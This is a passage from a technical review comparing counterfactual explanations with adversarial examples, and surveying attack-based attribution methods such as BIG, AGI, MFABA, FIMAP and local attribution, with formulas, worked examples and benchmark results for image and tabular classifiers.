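If the new input is used as the baseline, the choice of norm also determines the baseline. The falls in the last column are then the features' Shapley values, and they add up to 1.86. Feature 1 gets 80%, 94% or 100% of the credit, depending on the norm, compared with 22% for a baseline of zero.

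All three perturbations make feature 1 negative, which would be impossible if it were an income or a length. If no feature can go below zero, feature 1 can fall by only 0.2, and the smallest changes become

- ℓ∞: (−0.2, −2.863, +2.863, 0)
- ℓ2: about (−0.2, −2.919, +0.058, 0)
- ℓ1: (−0.2, −2.92, 0, 0)

Feature 2 now accounts for most of the fall under every norm, so a rule about which inputs are possible can matter more than the choice of norm.

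### What could justify a norm

Image attackers have reason to use ℓ∞ because a small enough change to every pixel is invisible. Someone explaining a decision wants the change to be noticed and usually wants it to involve few features. In *Explainable Information Retrieval*, a survey of ways to explain search engines, Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) point out that scores for hundreds of features are hard to interpret even if the features are ordinary words. This difficulty favours ℓ1, which tends to change few features.

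Plain ℓ1 distance still depends on units. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggested dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data. Suppose this is 0.1 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2 and 1 for the others. Lowering feature 1 by 0.93 then gives a scaled change of 9.3, while lowering feature 2 by 3.72 gives only 1.86, so the explanation uses feature 2 (provided it can go below zero). Recording feature 2 in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both its change and its typical variation by 100, so the scaled change stays the same. But the explanation for the same applicant and model could change if the bank measured typical variation among other customers.

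For an applicant who wants to act on the explanation, the distance should reflect the effort needed to make the changes. But a year's extra salary and one fewer open loan have no natural common scale, and the effort may differ between applicants.

Philosophers have the same difficulty defining closeness. Freiesleben traces counterfactual explanations to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q is true in the closest possible world in which S is true. Lewis admitted that the vague notion of closeness was the weak point of his theory.

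None of these reasons for choosing a distance comes from the model. A norm can be right for a particular purpose. Similarly, Shanklin and colleagues argued in 2026 that how an explanation will be used should determine how people test it. "The nearest counterfactual" is therefore an incomplete description unless the purpose is specified.

### Meaningful features

Attacks and counterfactual explanations may solve the same problem, yet attacks seem to expose a defect in the model while counterfactuals seem to explain it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name". They argued that it usually explains nothing because attackers use unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many variables, and because the resulting images don't belong to any possible world.

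Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Attacks that change a single pixel are as sparse as possible, and the changed pixel is plainly visible, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone understand why the network changed its answer. Adversarial images also belong to possible worlds, because people already encounter manipulated images, and adversarial images have fooled networks even after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

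Browne and Swift answer that the two cases differ in what the features mean. Income and body-mass index mean something to the person who gets the explanation, while the redness of one pixel doesn't. Lists of incomes and lists of pixel values are handled the same way mathematically, so they argue that no improvement in the search can supply the missing meaning. They imagine a counterfactual about the inside of the network instead: it labelled an image "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and it would have chosen "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Such explanations depend on finding neurons with clear meanings, but they note that many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

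The four-feature model supports part of their case, because "lower feature 1 by 0.93" is correct but explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what feature 1 is. Freiesleben, however, gives counterexamples in both directions. Researchers attack models of loan data, where every feature has a clear meaning, by changing features that experts consider irrelevant. Others have produced apparently meaningful counterfactual images without first finding meaningful neurons. Familiar features therefore make a counterfactual easier to communicate, but they don't determine whether it is an attack.

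### Misclassification and closeness

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition. A counterfactual is an input that is as close as possible to the original but gets a different prediction. An adversarial example only has to be within some distance ε of the original, but the model must misclassify it. A counterfactual becomes an explanation when someone presents it in a form people can understand.

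In his main argument, he imagines a classifier that is always right. Given a picture of a 3, the closest picture that this classifier labels a 9 will be a real 9 that resembles the 3. That picture is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because an adversarial example has to fool the classifier, and nothing fools this one.

He illustrates the difference with a loan application. A counterfactual explanation might be that the applicant would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. In an attack, the applicant might claim two more pets than they have, if owning pets happens to raise the chance of approval and the bank doesn't check.

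Freiesleben also explains why the closest input that changes a photograph's label is so often misclassified. The training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes are far apart. That input therefore probably lies in a region without training data, where the network isn't reliable. Models with a few tabular features tend to extrapolate better, and sparse changes often preserve the usual relations between features.

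The perfect classifier shows that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts. But whether the model misclassifies an input depends on the input's true label, which is a fact about the world. The ℓ1 flip in the four-feature model, (−0.73, 3, 4, 5), is a correct counterfactual if the input's true class has also changed and an adversarial example if it hasn't. The model computes the same thing in both cases, so the flip is equally good evidence of how it works. Freiesleben accepts that misclassified counterfactuals can be useful, particularly for finding bugs and contesting decisions.

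Some decisions may not have a true label. Browne and Swift distinguish a prediction such as a house price, which people can later compare with the facts, from a loan refusal, where the model's output determines the outcome. Freiesleben restricts adversarial examples to inputs that have a true label and concedes that nobody has properly formalised misclassification for attacks. He suggests formalising it with a causal model, which could identify changes to causally irrelevant features, such as pet ownership, that shouldn't affect the decision.

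Freiesleben considers closeness the less important difference, but it is the more important one when perturbations are read as explanations. An attack that changes the input more than necessary may contain changes that played no part in the flip. In his example, two approved loan applications differ only in gender, which has no effect on the model's decision. If a rejected applicant sees the one further from their own, gender appears to be a reason for the refusal. An attacker may have good reason to overshoot, because adversarial examples further past the boundary often fool other models too. Freiesleben therefore warns against taking counterfactuals from gradient steps that don't guarantee the smallest change. The guarantee also depends on the norm, since feature 4 can change under ℓ∞ without increasing the distance.

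Even a perfect counterfactual describes the model, not the world. By the time a loan applicant earns the higher salary specified by the counterfactual, she may be five years older, and the model may reject her because of her age.

### When the two methods coincide

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared particular algorithms instead of definitions. For a linear model and a squared ℓ2 distance, the problem of Wachter and colleagues has an exact solution:

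δ = (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖₂²) · w

In a linear model, the counterfactual perturbation is proportional to the weights for every value of λ. DeepFool and the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack also move along the weights. The three methods therefore differ only in how far they move, and all rank the features as the gradient does. The only information the counterfactual adds to the gradient is the distance to the other class.

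The explanation matches DeepFool exactly if s = 0 and λ approaches zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two match at λ = ‖w‖₂²/(‖w‖₂² − 1), but they drop a factor of 1/λ in their appendix derivation. In the four-feature model, their value of λ is about 1.31. Substituting it into the formula above lowers the score only to 0.44, so the prediction doesn't change. The error affects the perturbation's length but not its direction.

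Treating a nonlinear model as linear near the input gives upper bounds on the distance between the counterfactual and the adversarial example. These bounds tighten as the score approaches the target and as the gradient shrinks, so the methods should agree most for inputs close to the decision boundary.

They tested this on three datasets: Adult (predicting whether someone earns over $50,000), COMPAS (whether to release a defendant on bail) and German Credit (whether an applicant qualifies for credit). They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. None of the measured distances exceeded the limits.

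They also compared two methods that search for realistic inputs, the C-CHVAE method for counterfactuals and the "natural adversarial example" attack (NAE). Both use a generative model, which turns a short code into a complete input, so the result should resemble the training data. Each method looks for the smallest change to the code that changes the prediction. If both use the same generative model and may change every feature, their objectives are identical.

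To see whether the methods changed the same features most, Pawelczyk and colleagues calculated rank correlations between perturbations, where 1 means identical rankings. The averages for the neural networks were:

| Attack | Wachter method, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Wachter method, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
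| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

An explanation method and an attack agree closely if both search directly over the features or both search through a generative model. They agree less if only one uses a generative model. The range of inputs a method can search therefore predicts its output better than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

The design of the experiments probably raised the agreement. Every method used the ℓ2 norm, not the weighted ℓ1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended, and the explanation methods could change any feature, including those an applicant can't. C-CHVAE and NAE also shared a generative model. The results show that counterfactual methods can reproduce attacks under these conditions, but a bank that used a distance favoring sparse changes and held an applicant's age constant could get quite different explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues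 ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models.

### Keeping the network's inner layers steady

Changing how we search for perturbations of photographs can also make them more informative. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell asked why the smallest edit that stops a network from classifying a photograph as a bird doesn't mainly alter the bird. They suspected exploding gradients. Each layer of a deep network can amplify a change from the layer before, so an attack can exploit directions in which a tiny change to the input grows enormously.

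Their 2021 method penalises this growth. Let M(x′) be the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so that the label has changed once M falls below zero. The method minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σₗ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖₂² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where T is a target below zero and C⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l. Without the middle term, called the perceptual loss, this would be an ordinary ℓ2 attack. The middle term makes it expensive to disturb the chosen layers. For most experiments Elliott and colleagues used T = −2, λ′ = 10,000 and λ = 1 on VGG-19, a network for recognising objects.

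To turn the perturbation into a heatmap, they average the squared changes over the colour channels at each pixel and then optionally blur the result. They ran four tests:

- Localisation: draw a box around the largest highlighted region and count an error if it overlaps too little with a box that people drew around the object.
- Deletion: turn the highest-scored pixels grey one after another. A lower average class score is better.
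- Insertion: restore the highest-scored pixels to a blurred image. A higher average class score is better.
- Pointing game: check whether the highest-scored pixel lies on the object.

| | Localisation error | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | – | 0.19 | 0.51 | 76.3% |
| Attack without perceptual loss | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 81.2% |
| Attack with perceptual loss | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 85.1% |
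| Best other method | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 88.0% |

The deletion and insertion results for the attacks were measured without blurring. The perceptual loss improved all four results, and multiplying the perturbation by the gradient reduced the localisation error further, to 0.41. Blurring raised the insertion score to as much as 0.63 but made the deletion score worse.

As a simple baseline, Elliott and colleagues scored each pixel by how much it changed when they blurred the photograph, without using the network. The baseline scored 0.14 for deletion (lower is better) and 0.59 for insertion (higher is better). With the same amount of blur, the ordinary attack, which has no perceptual loss, did worse on both (0.15 and 0.54), while the attack with perceptual loss did better (0.11 and 0.62).

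Small differences from the other methods deserve some caution because the researchers chose different layers for different tests. For localisation, they made that choice using 1,000 images that were apparently half of the test set.

People still can't see the constrained perturbations, so they can't tell from the changed photograph what would have had to be different. The heatmap shows where the changes are, but it squares them, so it doesn't show whether each pixel became lighter or darker. The method therefore starts from a counterfactual but produces an attribution.

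### Whether the constraints build in the answer

Elliott and colleagues say their penalty is meant to stop the attack from exploiting exploding gradients, and that it uses only the network's own layers, without boxes, human judgements or a separate model of what natural photographs look like. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the highlighted areas spread away from the objects. Changing the weights shouldn't have made much difference if the maps merely reflected what people expect to see in a photograph. Both the penalty's design and this result count against the objection that the method builds in the expectation that a network recognises birds by looking at birds.

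This answers the objection to the formula but not the objection to the choice of layers. Localisation and the pointing game give higher scores to maps that match the regions people marked. If a network recognised a waterbird by the water, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail both tests. The improvement in the deletion test, from 0.10 to 0.07, is better evidence because it depends on the network's response rather than on where people think the object is.

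Khakzar and colleagues found that PGD attacks partly relied on neurons that had been inactive in the original prediction. A penalty on changes inside the network should discourage this and keep the search closer to the computation that produced the prediction, though Elliott and colleagues don't use this argument to defend it. But the perturbations that the penalty rules out expose real fragility in the network, and someone who wants to know how the model could fail needs them. Other researchers change the network instead of the search, through adversarial training or optimal-transport networks.

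### A network that outputs perturbations

Searching for a new perturbation for every input is slow. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, in *FIMAP*, trained a neural network to produce one immediately. FIMAP stands for "Feature Importance by Minimal Adversarial Perturbation", and it works for any classifier, even one without gradients:

1. Record the classifier's predictions on a dataset.
2. Train a surrogate, a neural network s that imitates those predictions.
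3. Freeze the surrogate and train another network, g, which takes an input x and outputs a perturbation p = g(x).

For a two-class model, the training of g minimises, over the whole dataset,

H(ȳ, s(x + p)) + λ · size(p)

where ȳ is the opposite of the original prediction, H is the cross-entropy between ȳ and the surrogate's output, and size(p) depends on the ℓ2 norm. The first term rewards a changed prediction and the second rewards a small perturbation. For categories such as occupation, g outputs probabilities for the possible values, and the method samples a new value from them instead of adding a number.

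Chapman-Rounds and colleagues first used an artificial dataset with two features and two crescent-shaped classes. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no useful gradient. The surrogate matched the forest's predictions on 98.1% of test points, and 97.7% of the perturbations flipped the label. They then reversed the sign of each perturbation and compared the results with the weights of LIME's local linear models, finding an average cosine similarity of 0.936 over 2,000 points.

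They had to reverse the signs because a perturbation points towards the other class, while LIME's weights point away from it. In the four-feature model, the two directions would then match exactly under ℓ2, because the smallest perturbation that changes the class is proportional to −w and a linear model fitted to the scores has weights w.

LIME took 214 seconds to explain the 2,000 points. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and 0.013 seconds to produce all its explanations, making it about four times as fast overall on this task and about 16,000 times as fast after training. The paper claims a gain of five orders of magnitude, which is more than these timings show. The length of each perturbation indicates how close the input is to the decision boundary. The shortest 10% followed the boundary closely, and the researchers suggest examining such cases more carefully.

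They argue that features which contribute substantially to the smallest perturbation must also have contributed substantially to the prediction. The four-feature model is a counterexample unless the flipped input is used as the baseline. Feature 2 produced 81% of the score relative to a zero baseline, but it accounts for only 6% of the fall in score in the nearest ℓ2 flip. Agreement with LIME doesn't show that they are right, since LIME also estimates local weights and would favour feature 1 as well.

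FIMAP's perturbations of handwritten digits are easy to recognise. It changed a random forest's prediction from 8 to 3 by removing part of the strokes on the left, and from 3 to 8 by partly filling the gaps. It didn't complete either change, because the prediction had already flipped. This is some of the better evidence that a minimal perturbation can make sense to people, though it comes from a classifier that only distinguished two digits.

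The results for the Adult data are harder to interpret:

| | Age | Years of education | Weekly hours | Category changed | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 36 → 40.5 | 9 → 9 | 40 → 42.7 | race: Black → White | low → high |
| Person 2 | 32 → 39.8 | 9 → 5 | 40 → 42 | sex: female → male | low → high |
| Person 3 | 31 → 39.7 | 11 → 5.3 | 40 → 41.8 | job: managerial → sales | high → low |

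Chapman-Rounds and colleagues say that changing person 1's race was sufficient to flip the prediction. But the perturbation also changed age and working hours, so this example doesn't show that changing race alone was enough. They could have checked by changing only race and querying the random forest again. For persons 2 and 3, the perturbation raises age by about eight years and removes several years of education, although one prediction goes up and the other goes down. It is hard to read the same changes as reasons for opposite outcomes. The researchers suggest that correlations between variables in the decision boundary are responsible and leave the mechanism to further work.

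The surrogate may also contribute. Its predictions differed from the forest's on about 12% of test cases here, and Freiesleben warns that counterfactuals from a surrogate can mislead if the surrogate doesn't represent the original model well enough. The training also doesn't guarantee the smallest change for each person, since g learns one rule for the whole dataset.

FIMAP makes fewer assumptions about its inputs than image methods that group neighbouring pixels, and it presents this generality as an advantage. But it penalises changes to more than one category, to highlight the most important ones. It also has to decide how a change in race compares with four more years of age. It sets the penalty to 2.0 for categories and 0.1 for continuous features, because otherwise the method changed so many categories that the result was uninformative. FIMAP describes how to compare the two kinds of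 change as an open question.

### Pictures of a whole class

Perturbations can also show what a model has learned about a class, rather than explain one prediction. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues accumulated perturbations towards a chosen class until recognisable features of its objects emerged. A sequel, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), added an attack that makes a network confuse one whole category with another. These images can show which visual patterns push the network towards a label, but not which of those patterns were present in a particular photograph, or the smallest change that would have made the network label it differently.

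## Attributions summed along the path of an attack

An iterative attack visits a sequence of inputs, called the attack path, and computes a gradient at each one to reach its final perturbation. Rahnama and Tseng (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, ranked features by how an attack on the network behaved. Since 2021, a family of methods has used an attack to choose a path and computed attribution scores from the gradients along it.

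These methods share one sum. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k steps, feature i's score is roughly

Aᵢ = Σₖ gᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) · (xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Each term multiplies the slope for feature i by the distance the feature moved, which estimates how much that movement changed the output. If the steps are small, the features' scores add up to the change in output between the two ends of the path. Integrated gradients is the special case where the path is a straight line from a chosen baseline.

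Suppose the attack takes sign steps of size η. Feature i then moves by η·sign(gᵢ), and its term in the sum is

gᵢ · η·sign(gᵢ) = η|gᵢ|

The path moves all features equally, and multiplying by the gradient restores the differences between them. In the four-feature model, with weights (2, 0.5, −0.01, 0), eight steps of 0.1 bring the score below zero, and the first three features' totals are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.008. Feature 1 receives 80% of the total attribution, the same share as after one step, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. Following a path can add information to the plain gradient only if the gradient changes along the path.

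### BIG: a straight line from the boundary

Zifan Wang, Matt Fredrikson and Anupam Datta proposed boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) in 2021. BIG uses adversarial attacks to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, then computes ordinary integrated gradients with that point as the baseline. Their paper also relates attributions in robust models to the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

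The scores account for the whole difference between the photograph and a black image when the baseline is black, but only for the difference between the photograph and a nearby image with another label when the baseline is on the boundary. In the four-feature model, moving to the boundary baseline raised feature 1's share of the credit from 22% to about 94% under ℓ2. A boundary baseline can also give credit to black pixels, because the attack usually changes them.

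In *MFABA*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticised the straight-line path because it can pass through inputs where the loss is lower than at the original. They call these inputs "non-aggressive" because an attacker wouldn't stop there. Their heatmaps looked cleaner when they left these inputs out, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output because part of the integral is missing.

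### AGI: curved paths towards other classes

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, wanted to avoid choosing a baseline by hand. If a black image and white noise both contain no signal, they asked, why prefer the black one? Their method, adversarial gradient integration (AGI), explains a label by what distinguishes the image from each of the other classes. For a true class t and a false class c, it works as follows:

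1. Compute the gradients of both classes' outputs, f_t and f_c.
2. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises f_c.
3. Add −(∂f_t/∂xᵢ) · ε·sign(∂f_c/∂xᵢ) to pixel i's score. This is the estimated fall in the true class's output caused by moving that pixel.
4. Repeat until the network chooses class c or the attack reaches its step limit.

AGI then adds up the scores for several false classes. Each ImageNet photograph has 999 of them, so Pan and colleagues picked 20 at random.

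AGI chooses each step using the gradient of the class the attack is moving towards, but calculates attributions using the gradient of the class being explained, so a pixel's score can be negative. If raising a pixel's value would increase the outputs for both "Labrador" and "shepherd", the attack towards "shepherd" raises that pixel, and the step adds a negative amount to the pixel's score for "Labrador". This can't happen with only two classes, because their probabilities add up to 1. Their gradients are therefore exactly opposite, and every step adds ε|∂f_t/∂xᵢ| to the score of pixel i.

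Pan and colleagues justified the curved path as one meant to be straight in the network's last hidden layer. A class's output is usually a linear function of that layer, with weights w, so steepest ascent within the layer follows a straight line in the direction of w. They argued that backpropagating this direction gives the corresponding curve in the input, but in general it doesn't. Let J be the matrix describing how the layer responds to small changes in the input. The gradient step in the input is proportional to Jᵀw, and it changes the layer by an amount roughly proportional to JJᵀw, which usually points in a different direction from w. The actual algorithm departs further from the argument because it takes sign steps to avoid getting stuck before it reaches the boundary.

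They also assumed, without proving it, that the AGI scores for all false classes together are equivalent to integrated gradients. Their reason was that the gradients of all the class probabilities sum to zero. That is true at any single input, but each attack visits different inputs, so the gradients needn't cancel across paths.

### MFABA: averaging the gradients at both ends of a step

MFABA (More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution) raises the loss of the correct class until the label changes, which typically takes 3 to 10 steps. It doesn't aim at a particular class because, Zhu, Chen and colleagues argued, an attack aimed at a distant class can miss the boundary that matters for the original prediction.

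The simple sum at the start of this section uses only the gradient at the beginning of each step. MFABA averages the gradients at the two ends:

Aᵢ = Σₖ ½ · ( gᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) + gᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾) ) · (xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)

This is the trapezoid rule for estimating an integral. Zhu, Chen and colleagues derived it from a second-order Taylor expansion by replacing the matrix of second derivatives, which is slow to compute, with the difference between successive gradients. The attack has already computed almost all of these gradients, so the correction adds very little computation.

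Suppose an attack takes two sign steps of 0.01, and three features have these gradients along the way:

| | Gradients at x⁽⁰⁾, x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾ | Simple sum | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Feature 3 | 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 |

Feature 1 has the smallest gradient at the original input, but MFABA ranks it first because its influence grows as the attack proceeds. Feature 3 moves up by 0.01 and then back to its starting value. MFABA still gives it some attribution, but BIG would give it none if the attacked input were the baseline, because BIG multiplies by the feature's total change.

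The researchers measured how far the scores' sum differed from the actual change in loss. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with a ResNet-50, the average error fell from 10.2% with the simple sum to 4.2% with the trapezoid rule. On ImageNet with an EfficientNet, it fell from 2.1% to 1.2%. (The printed formula for this error is the sum divided by the loss change, which would be 1 for a perfect method, so the reported values are presumably distances from 1.)

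MFABA uses class probabilities instead of the raw scores they are computed from. In the researchers' example, an attack changes the raw scores of three classes from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The label switches from the third class to the second even though the third class's raw score rises, so an attribution based on raw scores would have the wrong sign overall. The third class's probability does fall, from about 35.6% to 33.8%.

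MFABA's clearest advantage is speed. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, Zhu, Chen and colleagues processed 51.6 images per second with MFABA, 6.8 with integrated gradients, 0.37 with BIG and 0.28 with AGI.

### Sign steps against normalised steps

MFABA has two versions. The "smooth" version moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues remark, a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.71. The "sharp" version divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, which keeps the relative sizes of its entries.

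In a single smooth step, the second pixel's score is still 71 times the first's, because both pixels move equally and the second's slope is 71 times as steep. In a sharp step, the second pixel also moves 71 times as far, so its score is 71², or 5,041, times the first's. The ranking is the same in both versions.

The researchers compared the versions using the insertion and deletion tests, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018 and Elliott and colleagues also ran. Deletion replaces pixels with a fill-in value such as black, starting with the highest-ranked. Insertion starts from an image of only the fill-in value and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each score is the original class's probability averaged over all the steps (the area under its curve). A good attribution has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

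Zhu, Chen and colleagues reported these results, with the insertion score first and the deletion score second:

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.2792 / 0.0445 | 0.1441 / 0.0387 | 0.1018 / 0.0297 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3215 / 0.0445 | 0.1467 / 0.0302 | 0.0973 / 0.0249 |
| BIG | 0.4840 / 0.0557 | 0.2911 / 0.0485 | 0.2274 / 0.0390 |
| AGI | 0.4629 / 0.0590 | 0.3695 / 0.0383 | 0.2910 / 0.0320 |
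| MFABA, smooth (sign steps) | 0.5368 / 0.0640 | 0.3211 / 0.0574 | 0.2808 / 0.0424 |
| MFABA, sharp (normalised steps) | 0.5407 / 0.0627 | 0.3237 / 0.0566 | 0.2856 / 0.0410 |

The sharp version did better in all six comparisons, but by less than 0.005 each time. On a third test, which relates the network's accuracy to the amount of information in the image, the smooth version did better on Inception-v3 (0.5389 against 0.5367), and the two versions were almost equal on the other two networks.

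Such small gaps aren't surprising, because insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, and the two versions order them identically after a single step at the same input. The orders can differ only because later steps visit different inputs. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of changing every value by the same amount, because the two versions' steps may have differed in length. If both used the stated step size of 0.01, a smooth step on an image with 150,528 values had an ℓ2 length of about 3.9, compared with 0.01 for a sharp one.

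Both versions also had the worst deletion scores in the table on all three networks, behind the plain saliency map and integrated gradients. So the pixels MFABA ranked first were good at restoring the prediction, but removing them was less effective at destroying it.

### How much the scores depend on the test

The choice of fill-in can decide which method wins. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) considers a linear model with a fill-in of zero and shows that any ranking other than that of gradient times input gets a worse score. The four-feature model, with input (0.2, 3, 4, 5), gives an example. The scores below average the model's output over the four deletions or insertions:

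| Ranking | Order of features | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-step path | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.355 | 1.505 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.070 | 1.790 |

If the fill-in is instead the attacked input (0.1, 2.9, 4.1, 5), the sign-step path gives the best possible order. An attack-based attribution explains the difference between the original and the attacked input, but these tests usually measure the difference between the original and a blank input.

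Comparing attributions with a random ranking is another useful check. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) did this, using random numbers as the fill-in, and found that two established methods, SHAP and MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than the random ranking. The MFABA comparison did not include a random ranking.

Several of the MFABA researchers reran the tests for a new method in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), first using the same procedure as earlier papers. Most of the old scores barely changed, but the saliency map's insertion score on Inception-v3 rose from 0.279 to 0.533, almost level with MFABA's 0.538. The saliency map was also slightly behind MFABA on ResNet-50 (0.315 to 0.320) and VGG16 (0.270 to 0.279), but it was ahead on MaxViT-T,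 a network that combines convolutions with a transformer (0.490 to 0.441). AGI's score also rose, and it now beat MFABA on all four networks.

The near-tie between MFABA and the saliency map is consistent with how sign steps work. One step ranks pixels by |gᵢ|, as the saliency map does, and a few more steps might not change the order much. The original gap may have come from ranking pixels by the signed gradient, which puts pixels with strongly negative gradients last. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores, which removes the sign, improved the plain gradient's results in ROAR.

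Zhu, Jin and colleagues also found that the software behind several earlier papers was biased because it ranked pixels separately within each colour channel. When they ranked all the values together, MFABA's insertion score on Inception-v3 fell from 0.538 to 0.323, and the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.321 to 0.109. These changes are far larger than the gap between smooth and sharp steps. The saliency map's score stayed close to MFABA's, at 0.312.

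On another set of 1,000 images, however, the saliency map scored only 0.070 on the corrected test with Inception-v3, and MFABA scored 0.228. The table with these scores contains at least one mistake, because its MaxViT-T and VGG16 results are identical to the last digit.

The corrected results also allow a rough comparison with chance. If insertion and deletion use the same fill-in, a random ranking should score the same on both, since both tests feed the network random subsets of the original pixels. On MaxViT-T, MFABA scored 0.281 on insertion and 0.429 on deletion, so it must have done worse than a random ranking on at least one test.

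### What the sum proves

Zhu, Chen and colleagues argue that MFABA satisfies the sensitivity axiom because its scores add up to the change in loss, so some scores must be nonzero if the loss changes. A change in loss does imply that some feature has a nonzero score, but the axiom requires a nonzero score for the only feature that differs between the input and the baseline.

Attributions along a path can sum to the change in output and still fail the axiom. For example, f = x₁(1 − x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), which differ only in x₁. On a path that goes from (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₁ changes only while x₂ = 1, where it has no effect on f. The whole rise happens when x₂ returns to 0, so x₂ gets an attribution of 1 and x₁ gets 0.

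A gradient attack wouldn't take this route. If its steps are small and follow the gradient of the same loss used to compute the attributions, each step adds η|gᵢ| to feature i's score, so every feature that moves gets a positive score. This is a better argument for MFABA than the argument about the sum, but it doesn't apply to AGI, which moves along one class's gradient and computes attributions from another's.

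It also says nothing about features that never move. Consider again the saturated model f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁) + 0.01·x₂ at the input (2, 1), and suppose the label changes when f falls below 0.5. The gradient with respect to x₁ is zero, so the attack leaves x₁ alone and lowers x₂ until it reaches −50. All the credit goes to x₂, although x₁ produced about 99% of the output relative to a baseline of zero. Both the AGI and MFABA papers use the one-feature version of this model to criticise saliency maps, but an attack that starts on the flat part fails in the same way. (In a deep network, changing other features can sometimes move the model off the flat part.)

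BIG technically satisfies sensitivity here. Its baseline would be (2, −50), which has the same x₁ as the input, so the axiom doesn't require any credit for x₁. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also satisfies the axiom but gives x₁ a score of 1, so the axiom can't determine which baseline to use.

All these scores divide up the difference between the original input and one that fools the network. They can reasonably divide credit for the attack, but a pixel that strongly supports the prediction may get little credit if changing it slightly has no effect. The baseline also changes with every photograph, so equal scores in two photographs don't necessarily mean equal contributions to their labels.

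Pan and colleagues preferred adversarial examples to conventional baselines because a targeted adversarial example is "clearly defined" as the closest input that gets the target label. But their algorithm takes sign steps until the label changes, without searching for the closest such input, so the endpoint depends on the step size, the norm and the classes in the random sample. Mądry and colleagues also found, using random restarts, that many very different perturbations raised the loss by about the same amount, which makes the problem worse. Using AGI therefore means choosing an attack instead of a baseline.

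### Paths that leave the data

A gradient is informative about a model's normal behaviour only if it is taken at an input the model might plausibly receive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues argue that integrated gradients and attack paths often break this condition. In their example, the input is (6, 8, 6, 10) and the baseline is zero, so the midpoint of the path is (3, 4, 3, 5), which they say the model would almost never receive. Attacks start closer to real data, but the researchers report that attacked images usually lose their original label after two or more steps. They also argue that once an attack has destroyed the features of a cat, it makes no sense to measure how much the remaining features matter to the label "cat".

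Their reply is local attribution (LA), which stays close to the original input. Each pixel may move by at most εᵢ = xᵢ/s, where s is usually 20, so a pixel can change by up to 5% of its own value. The simplest approach would be to average the change in loss over this neighbourhood, but to first order the increases and decreases cancel. LA therefore picks a nearby input x̃, takes a sign step from it, and credits each pixel with its effect:

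Aᵢ = average of (εᵢ/2) · |∂L(x̃)/∂xᵢ|

It does this with untargeted steps and with steps towards other classes, and combines the results.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared LA with eleven methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and reported an average improvement of 38.21% in insertion scores. With the corrected ranking, the insertion scores of LA and its closest rival were:

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T |
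|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA | 0.544 | 0.520 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| Best other method | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.329 | 0.521 |

With the uncorrected ranking, a method called AttEXplore narrowly beat LA on VGG16.

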